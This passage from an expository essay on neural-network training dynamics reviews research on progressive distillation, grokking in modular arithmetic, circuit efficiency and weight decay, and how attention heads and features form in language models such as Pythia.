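The middle checkpoint was less accurate than the finished teacher, but its mistakes were informative because its outputs were correlated with each of the six relevant bits separately. These correlations appeared during the sudden improvement and faded as the teacher finished learning. A perfect teacher gives the same answers as the labels, so it doesn't provide this extra information.

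A teacher's mistakes can help a student learn the parity of three bits. Suppose a half-trained teacher answers correctly when there are zero, one or three −1s, but incorrectly when there are two. It is right on five of the eight inputs, and its answers have a correlation of 0.25 with each of the three bits, whereas the correct labels have none. The student can therefore identify the relevant bits one at a time, and the leap complexity falls from 3 to 1.

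Panigrahi and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified form of training, a student can learn a parity from fewer examples with an intermediate teacher than with the labels or a finished teacher. Learning a parity of k out of d bits from the labels or a finished teacher takes at least about d^(k−1) examples, as is usual for parities. For six bits out of 100, that is 10 billion examples, ignoring constants.

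Detecting a single relevant bit lowers the student's loss immediately, because the loss measures disagreement with the half-trained teacher, but it would not lower the loss on the true labels. The teacher learned from the true labels, so the half-trained teacher's answers aren't strictly necessary, but the teacher was much wider and so had many more chances to find the relevant bits. The student also receives only the teacher's answers, not its circuit, so the experiment doesn't show that the student builds the same parts as the teacher.

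The pattern may extend beyond parity. Progressive distillation also helped transformers fill in missing words in sentences from artificial grammars and in text from Wikipedia and books. Later checkpoints of the teacher captured patterns over longer stretches of text. The intermediate steps are much harder to define in these tasks than in parity.

### A curriculum designed from a circuit

Odonnat and colleagues designed their curriculum after looking inside a network. In their task, a network adds the first five numbers in a list and ignores the rest, and the sum wraps around to 0 when it reaches a number *p*. When *p* is 2, every number is 0 or 1 and the task is parity.

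A one-layer transformer solved the parity version in two stages. Its attention head took information from the zeros among the first five numbers, which in effect counted them. The next layer turned the count into "even" or "odd". In a very small version of the network, the outputs of the attention head formed six clusters, one for each possible sum from 0 to 5, even though the answer requires only two categories.

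This attention developed roughly as Pope argues that circuits serving many examples do. Early in training, some batches strengthened attention to irrelevant numbers, perhaps because those numbers helped the network memorize a few examples. Later batches often reversed those changes. Attention to the first five numbers grew more consistently and eventually dominated.

The curriculum uses the count, which also helps when *p* is 4. Odonnat and colleagues trained a network for 3,000 passes through parity data and then 7,000 passes through data with *p* equal to 4. The second set contained 2,048 lists of 12 numbers, out of about 16.8 million possible lists. A network trained only on the second set memorized its examples and failed on new lists, while the network that had first learned parity answered correctly on new lists. In the very small version, the attention outputs now formed 16 clusters,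 one for each sum from 0 to 15.

Here the researchers identified the part before they taught it, and they saw a more detailed version of it in the final network. That is stronger evidence of reuse than a higher success rate alone. But parity training teaches the network which five positions matter as well as how to count, and either could explain the improvement. Training first on a task that uses the same five positions without counting would help separate these explanations.

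Odonnat and colleagues also measured the loss along a straight line between the memorizing network and the one trained with the curriculum. The loss rose steeply in between, which they take as the reason the first network couldn't reach the better solution. This is weak evidence, because a curved path might avoid the barrier. Even two networks that compute the same function can have a barrier on the straight line between them if their hidden units are in a different order.

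The count lowered the loss by itself in the sense that it made parity easy to solve. But the researchers had to provide a stage of training in which the count was useful, as with the simple skills of Michaud and colleagues. The experiment does not show that the count would have formed early from the harder data alone.

### Tasks with parts built in

These experiments, like the catalogue of known circuits, may make networks look more modular than they usually are, because researchers can clamp a task or turn it into a curriculum much more easily when they can name its parts in advance. Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks show effects as strong. They point out that narrow training often works, as with self-driving cars, which don't need to learn from a broad collection of text.

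Networks don't always develop separate parts for separate tasks. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated groups of parity tasks, each with three simple tasks and their composite. The connections showed no obvious division between the groups, and some neurons mattered for tasks in both. When the researchers deleted as many neurons as they could while keeping one composite skill recoverable, a little retraining often restored some of the other composite skill too. The overlap between the two skills varied a lot with the random starting weights.

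Further training on one composite task did separate the skills when it included a penalty that pushed whole groups of weights towards zero. The network could then keep the chosen skill with fewer neurons, and the other skill no longer came back. The original training had no such penalty, so it did little to keep the circuits apart. Adding or removing a simple task's examples may therefore change much more of the network than the circuit researchers intend to change.

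## Grokking: does a general circuit form without useful parts?

Without a curriculum, the network that Odonnat and colleagues trained on sums only memorized its examples. Some other networks memorize their examples, stay wrong on unseen cases for a long time, and then start to answer them correctly. This late jump, called grokking, looks like a counterexample to the idea that training builds circuits out of useful parts. By the time it happens, the network already gets every training example right and its training loss is close to zero, so a half-built general circuit seems to have nothing left to improve.

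### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, so that sums wrap around to 0 at 113. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs, using the whole training set at every step. The network soon got the training pairs right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about step 10,000, then rose to nearly 100 percent.

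Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm from the finished weights. The network places each number on a circle and adds by rotating. For example, if the numbers 0 to 6 sit evenly around a circle, they are 51.4 degrees apart. Adding 4 and 5 means rotating by 205.7 degrees and then by 257.1. The total is 462.9 degrees, or 102.9 after a full turn, which is the position of 2. This is correct because 9 is 2 modulo 7.

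The network works with cosines and sines instead of angles, and combines them through the identity

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*.

Each possible answer then gets a score, the cosine of the angle between its position and the total. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours on the circle score 0.62, which is uncomfortably close. A second circle, on which each number is twice as far around, separates them:

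| Possible answer | First circle | Second circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

Nanda and colleagues use the term "key frequencies" for the spacings that a network uses. Their main network had five, and removing any one raised the loss significantly. Removing everything else from the outputs lowered the test loss by 70 percent, which is strong evidence that the algorithm describes what the network does. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can lead to different circuits.

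### Growth before the jump

Once they knew the key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much the network used them at different points in training. For the "restricted loss", they kept only the key frequencies in the outputs. For the "excluded loss", they removed only those frequencies and tested the network on its training pairs. The excluded loss rises as the network comes to depend on the general circuit for examples it has already memorized.

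| Steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fell as the network memorized |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while training and test loss stayed flat |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss dropped suddenly, and the total size of the weights dropped sharply |

The general circuit was therefore growing for thousands of steps before test accuracy jumped. Until then, as *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains, "noise" from memorization outweighed its answers on unseen pairs. For example, if memorization adds 5 to the score of a wrong answer on an unseen pair and the general circuit adds 3 to the right one, the network answers wrongly. If these contributions change smoothly to 3.9 and 4.1, the answer suddenly becomes right. On training pairs both circuits favour the same answer, so training accuracy doesn't change.

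These measures make it very unlikely that the network drifted at random until it hit on the solution. As with hidden progress on parity, the weights moved steadily while the main loss curves showed little sign of it. But the measures depend on knowing the final key frequencies, and they can't be used to predict when the jump will come. They also don't explain why the circuit grew.

### What strengthens a circuit when the loss is near zero

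Weight decay is one possible answer, because it keeps changing the weights after the network has fitted its examples. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) illustrates this with a model that computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. Its only training example is 1 + 1 = 2, which any two weights that sum to 2 will fit. After about 10 steps the weights were close to 0 and 2, which would make 3 + 1 equal 2. Weight decay reduces the sum of the squared weights, so it then moved them slowly towards 1 and 1, where that sum is 2 instead of 4. Those weights give the right answer for every addition. The training loss stayed almost at zero as the weights moved.

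Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) apply a similar idea to whole circuits in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. A circuit is more efficient if it produces larger outputs from weights of the same total size. Larger outputs make the network more confident, which lowers the usual classification loss even when every answer is already right. Weight decay counters this by penalizing large weights. If the general circuit is more efficient than memorization, shifting weight to it can lower both the loss and the penalty.

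A small calculation shows how this could produce a long delay. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the network scores the right one higher by 0.2*g*² + 0.1*m*², where *g* is the size of the general circuit's weights and *m* that of the memorizing circuit's. Weight decay shrinks each at a rate of 0.01 times its size. While *g* is tiny, *m* grows until the push from the loss balances the decay, at which point the network gives the wrong answer a probability of 5 percent. The loss then pushes *g* up at a rate of 0.02 times its size, twice the rate of decay. So *g* grows by about 1 percent per unit of time and takes roughly 460 units to get from 0.01 to 1.

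As *g* grows further, the remaining error shrinks, the push on *m* becomes weaker than the weight decay, and memorization fades. In the end, the probability of the wrong answer is 2.5 percent, and the sum of the squared weights has fallen from about 29 to 18. With half as much weight decay, *g* takes twice as long to grow.

In this calculation, the general circuit is useful while it is still far too weak to affect accuracy. But the calculation treats the circuit as a single number, so a faint version of the whole circuit grows, and how its parts came to fit together is left unexplained. Varma and colleagues' own simulation has the same limitation. They represented each circuit as a fixed table of answers with an adjustable strength. Following Jermyn and Shlegeris, they made that strength a product of two weights so that they could control how fast it grew. Grokking appeared when the general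 circuit was both slower to learn and more efficient than the other circuit. The general circuit never grew when it was less efficient, and there was no delay when both circuits were equally fast to learn.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

Memorizing each new example requires larger weights, while a general circuit already covers new examples. Varma and colleagues therefore expected memorization to be more efficient than the general circuit below a critical dataset size. To check the premise, they first trained networks on random labels, which can only be memorized. As the dataset grew, these networks needed larger weights to produce the same outputs, while networks that relied almost entirely on the trigonometric circuit did not.

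They then predicted that a network could lose its general circuit, and they called this loss ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until test accuracy was 100 percent, then continued training them on only a subset of those pairs. If the subset was small enough, test accuracy fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. The networks saw no new examples that could have overwritten the old skill. The subset size below which this happened hardly depended on the strength of weight decay, as they had predicted. Results were similar on most of nine other tasks.

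The theory also allowed for semi-grokking, a late jump to middling test accuracy when the two kinds of circuit are about equally efficient. Out of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs, at least six ended this way. In other runs, accuracy paused before rising further. One run with 1,532 pairs reached about 55 percent after 8 million steps, stayed there for 10 million more, and then rose to 100 percent. Varma and colleagues speculate that the network had learned a second general circuit, more efficient than the first but slower to learn.

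These results are impressive because the theory predicted ungrokking before anyone had reported it. But efficiency doesn't fully determine which solution training reaches. Networks that started from random weights reached about 70 percent test accuracy with around 2,000 pairs, whereas networks that had already generalized kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. On small datasets, starting from a general circuit also led to a lower training loss than starting from random weights. So there were better solutions than the ones the random starts had reached, although some of those runs might have found them with more time. This fits the route-based explanation, in which training finds a good solution only if a path leads to it.

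### The exchange between Pope and Shah

A year before these papers, Pope and Rohin Shah argued about grokking in the comments under Pope's post. Pope explained it as shallow circuits merging into broader ones. For multiplication modulo 113, he imagined that a network could first learn separate rules for different ranges of products. Ordinary multiplication gives the right answer when the product is below 113, and subtracting 113 gives the right answer for products from 113 to 225. The network could later combine such rules into a general one. Each separate rule would be useful on its own and would already work on some pairs of numbers that weren't in the training data.

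Shah agreed that this is probably how most networks learn. He thought it would produce smooth loss curves and called it "very nicely analogous to evolution". But he saw grokking as an exception, because a simple mathematical task might have only two solutions, memorization and the true rule, with nothing useful in between. He thought training moved mostly at random after the network memorized the data, and that the network's confidence rose quickly once it came close to the true rule.

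Shah suggested a test. If training had already found the general circuit when test accuracy began to rise, the remaining steps should only need to strengthen it. Making those steps 100 times larger should then finish training about 100 times sooner. Pope's account seemed to require a longer sequence of mergers, which larger steps might not speed up. Pope and Tom Lieberum, who later worked with Nanda on the 2023 paper, both tried the test.

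| Experiment | Change in step size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lieberum, modular addition | 10 times larger once grokking began | Grokking took about 150 steps instead of 1,700 |
| Lieberum, modular addition | 100 times larger once grokking began | Accuracy collapsed |
| Pope | 10 times larger after step 1,000 | The network never fully generalized |
| Pope | 50 times larger after step 1,000 | The network generalized sooner |
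| Lieberum, combining rearrangements of five objects | Several increases | None helped |
| Lieberum, modular division | 5 times larger from the start | Training worked very well |
| Lieberum, modular division | 5 times larger once grokking began | The network lost its progress |

Shah at first called Lieberum's tenfold speed-up relatively strong evidence for his view. Pope replied that faster training supported neither side. In his own runs, larger steps first knocked training accuracy down to the level of test accuracy, and then both rose together for a while. The network seemed to be relearning the task in a different way instead of strengthening a circuit it already had. The addition runs were also possibly flawed, because Lieberum might have put *x* + *y* in the training set and *y* + *x* in the test set. A network could then get nearly half of the test pairs right just by ignoring order.

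After the division runs, Shah conceded that "you can't just 10x the learning rate once grokking starts". He had already said that Pope's results counted against his own account. But he conceded only that this prediction was wrong. Large steps can disrupt a finished circuit as easily as a series of unfinished ones, so the experiments couldn't show whether useful intermediate circuits exist.

### Grokking without weight decay

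Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some other restraint on training. In the run they show, the general circuit didn't seem to form at all. But other researchers had seen grokking without weight decay. Varma and colleagues called those cases the biggest limitation of their theory and guessed that gradient descent itself has an effect similar to weight decay's, but weaker.

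Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, traced much of the problem to rounding errors. Once a network gets every training example right, it can lower its loss by scaling up all its outputs, without changing any answer. They found that gradients soon point largely in this direction. The computer adds up the exponentials of the outputs to turn them into probabilities. Once the right answer's output leads the others by about 16, their exponentials are only about e^−16 times as large as the right answer's, too small to change the sum in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The calculated probability of the right answer is then exactly 1, the gradient for that answer is zero, and useful learning stops.

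Networks grokked without weight decay on modular addition, parity and a small set of handwritten digits when the exponential in the softmax was replaced with a function that grows more slowly. The total size of the weights rose substantially during this training, so grokking requires neither weight decay nor shrinking weights. Another experiment removed the part of each gradient that points along the current weights, which mostly scales them up. With this change, a transformer trained by SGD on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100 percent test accuracy within 400 steps, without a long period of memorization first.

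This suggests that the training loss itself pushes the network towards the general circuit, but the growth of the outputs normally hides that push. The second experiment is weaker evidence for this than the first, because removing this part of the gradient also limits how fast the weights grow, somewhat as weight decay does.

*When Data Falls Short* (2025) also reports grokking without weight decay, while the weights grow. It disputes Nanda and colleagues' view that the jump comes when weight decay clears away memorization. In the mathematical model of *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), a delay can also occur without weight decay, but weight decay affects how long the delay lasts and whether the network reaches a given level of test performance.

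Whether grokking requires weight decay is not entirely settled. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) acknowledges that classifiers can grok without it but reports no known case in regression, where the network predicts a quantity. Shrinking the weights is also not enough to produce a good solution. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) describes sudden changes in test error that follow the size of the weights, even in problems with too few examples to determine the right answer.

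Researchers still often describe grokking as a competition between circuits. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) summarizes the modular-addition work this way. It also cites experiments by Manir and Rupa in which grokking depended mainly on the training method and on regularization such as weight decay, and less on the network's architecture.

### Are there useful circuits in between?

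Later evidence contradicts Shah's early picture of random movement, and his paper with Varma replaces it with steady growth driven by efficiency. The paper still assumes, as Shah did earlier, that no circuits lie between the memorizing group and the general group, which is why test accuracy changes so sharply.

A long delay is poor evidence for such a gap. Nanda and colleagues found that their modular addition networks generalized immediately when trained on at least 60 percent of the pairs. Prieto and colleagues removed the delay on the same task by replacing 113 separate inputs for the numbers with random 14-bit codes, which made memorization harder. If a missing intermediate circuit caused the delay, it's hard to see why more examples or a different code would remove it so easily.

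The trigonometric circuit may also be more divisible than it looks. Before training, a network that gives all 113 answers equal probability has a loss of 4.73. One circle, with its scores multiplied by 10, would cut this to 2.67, so a single frequency is useful without the other four. After memorization the benefit is much smaller, because little error remains. But within one frequency, the circle positions, the products and the final scores still depend on one another.

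Pope was right that weight decay would be one of the most effective ways to bring about generalization, and partly right that breadth matters. Circuits that cover many examples have an advantage in efficiency, but it depends on how much weight they need to cover those examples, whereas Pope based his argument on how often training reinforces them. His idea that memorized pieces merge has less support. Nanda and colleagues found that the general circuit grew alongside memorization, which later disappeared, and they didn't report memorized pieces merging.

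The finished circuit for multiplication doesn't look like Pope's patchwork either. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a transformer learned to multiply by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. The network can add the exponents on a circle, just as it adds ordinary numbers. This doesn't rule out useful patches earlier in training.

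Nanda and colleagues compare circuit formation with evolution in an appendix they describe as speculative. The eye is usually explained as the result of small steps that were each useful. They find it natural to explain circuits the same way, but they argue that this explanation is incomplete. They trained a transformer on random tokens in which one stretch repeats. Because the tokens are random, a previous-token head can't lower the loss by itself, but the network still formed an induction circuit.

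They favor the explanation that random starting weights already contain weak versions of many circuits. For example, a head that spreads its attention evenly over 20 earlier tokens still takes 5 percent of its information from the previous token, which could make an early induction head slightly useful.

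## How circuits form in language models

When a model trains on ordinary text rather than Nanda and colleagues' random tokens, a previous-token head may help from the start, and nobody chooses in advance which parts the model should learn. Researchers can use checkpoints saved during training to see which parts form and in what order. Several of the studies below use Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. Each model trained on 300 billion tokens over 143,000 steps, and its developers saved 154 checkpoints, including eleven from the first 512 steps.

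### Heads and the tasks that use them

Tigges and colleagues tracked four simple tasks throughout this training. One was to complete the sentence about John, Mary and the drink. Another was to continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. The other two were to choose a pronoun that fits a name and to choose a verb that agrees with its subject.

The attention heads used in these tasks appeared after about the same number of training tokens in models of very different sizes. Most models had induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens, or roughly step 950, and learned the year task immediately afterwards. Successor heads, which make the next item in a sequence more likely ("Friday" after "Thursday"), appeared at a similar time. Name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models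 learned the name task.

Name-mover heads carry out the last step of the name task, so it isn't surprising that they form as the model learns the task. Induction heads are a better candidate for a reusable part, because they help with repeated text of any kind and both the name circuit and the year circuit use them. The timing fits the idea that induction heads were useful on their own before they became inputs to other circuits. But Tigges and colleagues only observed training, and didn't remove induction heads to see whether the later circuits would still form.

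Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn the tasks sooner. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights learned the name task fastest, while the two largest were about as slow as the model with 160 million. If training found these circuits by luck, models with more heads should have found them sooner because they had more chances. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn skills in order of how often they help predict the training data, and that order would be the same for every Pythia model. This explanation resembles Pope's argument about frequency, but it interprets the timing and does not test the argument.

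### The same algorithm with different heads

In the model with 160 million weights, one head began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. The main successor head lost its role towards the end of training, just as a head six layers later took it up. The model's performance on the tasks stayed steady throughout.

Tigges and colleagues then checked whether the algorithm for the name task had changed too. At the end of training it has three steps:

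1. Induction heads, along with heads that detect duplicate tokens in most of the models, pick up that "John" has occurred twice.
2. Another group of heads uses this to steer the name movers away from "John".
3. The name movers copy "Mary" to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

For each step, the researchers disabled the heads they had identified, then compared the damage with that of disabling every head that could have contributed to the step. The identified heads generally accounted for more than half of the effect, and for more than 70 percent in the last step. These shares stayed fairly stable across checkpoints, even as individual heads started or stopped contributing.

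A reader of Pope's post doubted that training could replace a working circuit without first making the network worse. Training can evidently replace single heads without that loss, although it isn't clear how. Other heads may already have been able to take over when one stopped doing its job. Tigges and colleagues mention this kind of self-repair but don't establish how it works.

The test starts only once every type of head is present, and it measures how far the model uses the algorithm found at the end of training. So it shows that the algorithm lasts, but not how it was assembled or whether a cruder one came before it. Stability also varies between tasks and models. The heads and layers that made up the pronoun circuit changed considerably even late in training, and circuits in larger models tended to be more stable.

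### How heads become different from one another

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied a much smaller transformer, with two attention layers and no layers of ordinary neurons. It learned common pairs of tokens first, then longer phrases, including phrases with gaps. Previous-token heads developed next, followed by induction heads, an order that Olsson and colleagues' experiments had left open. The order doesn't show whether the previous-token heads lowered the loss before the induction heads could use them.

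To follow individual heads, Wang and colleagues estimated each head's local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how precisely training has fixed the head's weights. Some settings of these weights, close to the current ones, raise the loss by less than a given small amount. Halving that amount shrinks the volume of these settings by a factor of 2^λ. For a single weight *w* with loss *w*², the range of acceptable values shrinks by a factor of √2, so λ is ½. Ten independent weights of this kind give a λ of 5, and adding weights that don't affect the loss doesn't change it.

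The curves for different attention heads were similar early in training and then separated. When an algorithm grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched what the heads did. In the second layer, heads that had memorized many phrases had the highest coefficients, while induction heads and bracket-matching heads had the lowest. A simple rule that covers many cases apparently takes less information to specify than a list of phrases.

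Heads continued to specialize within these groups. The two induction heads ended with nearly equal coefficients on general text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on code. Removing that head most harmed predictions involving punctuation and special characters. So training can divide a general job between heads, as well as merge narrow circuits into broader ones, as Pope emphasized.

The estimates are rough because the method assumes that the weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of heads more than the exact values.

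### Induction heads that take on another role

Given the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a language model has to infer that the task is to give opposites. Some attention heads carry a summary of the task, called a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations on a prompt without useful examples can make the model perform the task.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion weights. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over prompts for a task, inserted the average into prompts with shuffled example answers, and measured how much more probable the right answer became. They also tracked both types of head through eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models.

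| | Induction heads | Function-vector heads |
|---|---|---|
| First appearance | About step 1,000 | About step 16,000 |
| Growth | Sharp rise, then level or slightly down | Gradual until the end of training |
| Usual position | Early to middle layers | Slightly later layers |
| Effect of removal on learning from examples, in models above 1 billion weights | About the same as removing random heads | Large loss of accuracy |

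The removals in the last row exclude the strongest heads of the other type, because some heads do both jobs. The result qualifies Olsson and colleagues' account of in-context learning, which relied on the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million weights, that drop depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, so the two tests evidently measure different abilities.

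Many function-vector heads started as induction heads. Their induction scores were at first as high as those of heads that stayed induction heads, but fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no function-vector heads that became induction heads. Biologists call the reuse of a trait for a new function exaptation.

There are two possible explanations for why some function-vector heads start with high induction scores that later fall. Induction may be a stepping stone, which a head stops using once it has learned something more effective. This doesn't easily explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. Alternatively, the heads may combine induction with other mechanisms, and their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. In that case, function-vector heads with little induction behaviour should matter less,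 but removing them substantially hurt performance.

The stepping-stone explanation is plausible because a head that already attends to relevant earlier tokens may need only modest changes to also carry information about the task. The most direct test would be to suppress induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads form late or not at all, an experiment Yin and Steinhardt suggest for future work. Removing induction heads from a finished model can't replace this test, because function-vector heads may no longer depend on them by then.

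### Features that keep changing after accuracy levels off

An attention head can do several things at once, so other researchers track smaller units called features, which are directions in a model's activity that respond to something in the text. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) tracks features with crosscoders. Like a sparse autoencoder, a crosscoder breaks activity down into features, but it uses one set of features for several training checkpoints, so researchers can measure how much the same feature matters at each one.

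Researchers studied three models with about a billion weights each: Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM. Pythia's accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from near chance to above 90 percent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. At 1 billion tokens, the important features included detectors for word fragments such as "-ans". By 4 billion, there was a detector for plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students". Between 4 and 286 billion tokens, accuracy hardly changed, but new features kept gaining importance, including a detector for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions".

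The sequence doesn't always move steadily towards abstraction. Across three checkpoints, a feature that responds to the fragment "man" had 52 percent of its total effect on agreement at 1 billion tokens, 1 percent at 4 billion and 46 percent at 286 billion.

The multilingual model BLOOM at first had separate features for some grammatical functions in different languages, but later had shared ones. The overlap between English, French, Spanish and Portuguese fell slightly at 55 billion training tokens, then rose by the 341 billion mark. Hindi and Arabic had less overlap.

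This closely resembles Pope's idea that narrow circuits merge into broader ones, and Bayazit and colleagues describe the features as merging. But their measurements show only that narrow features lose importance while broad ones gain it. A broad feature might build on the narrow ones, or it might form separately and make them redundant. People also used judgement to label the features, after reading the passages that activated each one most strongly.

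### Where a part gets its gradient

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, address the question of usefulness more directly. Language models train only to predict the next token, but they also compute features that don't help with the next token at all. Rofin and colleagues divide the gradient that shapes a feature at a given position into three components:

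- The direct component comes from predicting the very next token.
- The pre-cached component comes from later predictions, when attention heads at later positions pick the feature up.
- The shared component comes from everything else. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so it may compute a feature here because the feature is useful elsewhere.

Rofin and colleagues tested the division on a small task. Each sequence starts with random tokens and continues with the tokens that most often followed "A" in the random part. A two-layer transformer can solve this if its first layer marks every token that comes after an "A" and its second layer collects the marked tokens. During the random part, the marks don't help predict the next token. When the researchers blocked the pre-cached component, the networks couldn't learn the task.

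The first part of this circuit got its training signal through the second, just as weight *a* got its signal through weight *b* in the two-weight network.

Rofin and colleagues also trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Only some squares affect which moves are legal next. The researchers estimated how much each component had pushed the network towards its final representation of the squares that do and the squares that don't. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals.

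| Component | Squares that affect the next move | Other squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.9 to 12.4 | −4.7 to 2.7 |
| Pre-cached | −2.0 to 0.7 | 0.6 to 3.1 |
| Shared | 4.8 to 12.5 | 2.9 to 9.9 |

The network learned the other squares too, but less well, and the direct component had no clear effect on them. Most of their support came from weights that were useful at other positions or in other games.

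In a small model trained on children's stories, blocking the pre-cached component raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29. But features for parts of speech and grammatical relations developed about as well without it, so they seem to have had an immediate use. The pre-cached component did affect a feature for how far into the story a token comes, but only from partway through training, possibly because a circuit that used the feature was forming then.

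This is some of the best evidence on how parts form in language models, because it measures what reinforces a feature at each training step. In the story model, the simple grammatical features fit the argument about useful parts well, while the position feature seems to have depended more on later use. But the method requires retraining the model with the same random choices, which takes too much computation for large models. For Gemma 2, a model with about 2 billion weights, Rofin and colleagues could estimate only the balance of direct and pre-cached components near the end of training.

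### Gradients that many examples share

Mircea and colleagues propose that gradients shared between training examples lead to general circuits. For example, suppose each of 1,000 examples has a gradient with a component of 0.1 along a direction they all share and a component of 1 along a private direction of its own. Averaging the gradients leaves the shared component at 0.1 but reduces each private component to 0.001. The loss on an example falls at a rate equal to its own gradient times the average gradient, summed over directions. The shared direction contributes 0.01 to this rate and the private one 0.001. Training therefore reduces each example's loss ten times faster through the shared direction, even though the example's own gradient is ten times larger along the private one.

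Gradients from different examples can also conflict. If one example pushes a weight up and another pushes it down equally hard, the average is zero and the model improves on neither. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that, in models with 14 million to 472 million weights, the loss falls much more slowly after a certain point in training. It attributes the slowdown to a growing conflict of this kind, in which the model can't improve on some examples without getting worse on others.

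Shared gradients could explain why training favours circuits that help on many examples. Like Pope's frequency argument, though, they don't explain how a circuit with several parts starts to form.

### What average loss and model outputs miss

The formation of induction heads changed the loss enough for Olsson and colleagues to see it, but most changes are too small to show in the average. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for these smaller changes by tracking the loss on each token separately and dividing each change in that loss among directions of movement in weight space. If a token's loss falls by 0.3 along one direction and rises by 0.3 along another, its ordinary loss curve stays flat.

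In one experiment, a transformer with 9 million weights learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions, because the network learned these at different times, but it did not separate the cases that involve carrying a 1. In the purest group, only 51 percent of the tokens involved a carry. When the loss was split by direction, the purest group reached 97 percent. About 36 percent of the new groups also showed a jump after the average loss had flattened out, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves did.

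In a model with 40 million weights trained on Wikipedia, the same method found groups for grammatical patterns. Two groups moved in opposite directions, one for noun phrases that rename the noun before them and one for similar-looking phrases such as list items. This kind of conflict between examples can slow training.

A jump along one direction doesn't necessarily mean the model has learned a new skill, since an opposite change along another direction can cancel it. The method also excludes tokens whose loss rises along the direction being studied. It is more useful for finding where to look for a circuit than for showing that one has formed.

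Dating a circuit's formation from a model's outputs has a separate problem, because the outputs also depend on the readout, which has to be learned too. The readout is the last set of weights, which turns the model's final internal state into scores for possible next tokens. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, give an example from the Pythia model with 1 billion weights. At training step 1,000, the model prefers "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". If the final model's readout replaces the early one, the same internal state favours "are".

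He et al. found that Pythia's readout reorganizes mainly between roughly steps 500 and 1,600, or 0.4 to 1.1 percent of the way through training. Induction heads and the first name movers appear at about the same time. Task accuracy depends on the readout, while an attention-based induction score does not. So a head that seems to appear just before a skill may have formed at the same time as the internal part of that skill, with the readout causing the delay.

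To test whether the readout affects such dates, He and colleagues trained small models with 31 million weights and varied how fast the readout learned. A faster readout made the outputs catch up with the internal states sooner but hardly changed the final loss. They trained each model only once. Also, even if a simple classifier can extract information from an internal state, the model may not use that information.

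Current methods are worst at detecting weak, half-formed circuits early in training, and the argument about useful parts depends on what those circuits do. Tigges and colleagues require a circuit to reach the 80 percent threshold with no more than 5 percent of a model's connections. When a model can barely do a task, there is little performance to recover, and they describe circuits from such checkpoints as generally not meaningful. The 5 percent limit could also exclude a computation spread thinly over many heads. Bayazit and colleagues likewise found features from early checkpoints harder to interpret.

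Knowing the exact order in which a model learns its abilities would not show whether the later ones depend on the earlier ones. Models learn common word pairs before grammatical agreement, but perhaps only because word pairs are more frequent and easier to learn. Comparing training checkpoints can at most rule out a proposed stepping stone, by showing that it appears after the ability it was supposed to support.

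### Fine-tuning

Developers usually keep training a language model after this initial stage, called pretraining. In fine-tuning, they train it on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. Gradient descent should adjust circuits the model already has more easily than it builds new ones from weak traces in the pretrained weights.

Prakash and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how a model with 7 billion weights keeps track of which object is in which box. The original model and its fine-tuned versions used essentially the same circuit, and the fine-tuned versions did better mainly because parts of that circuit worked better. But the original model could already do the task to some extent, so we can infer little from this result about what happens when a model starts with no working circuit.

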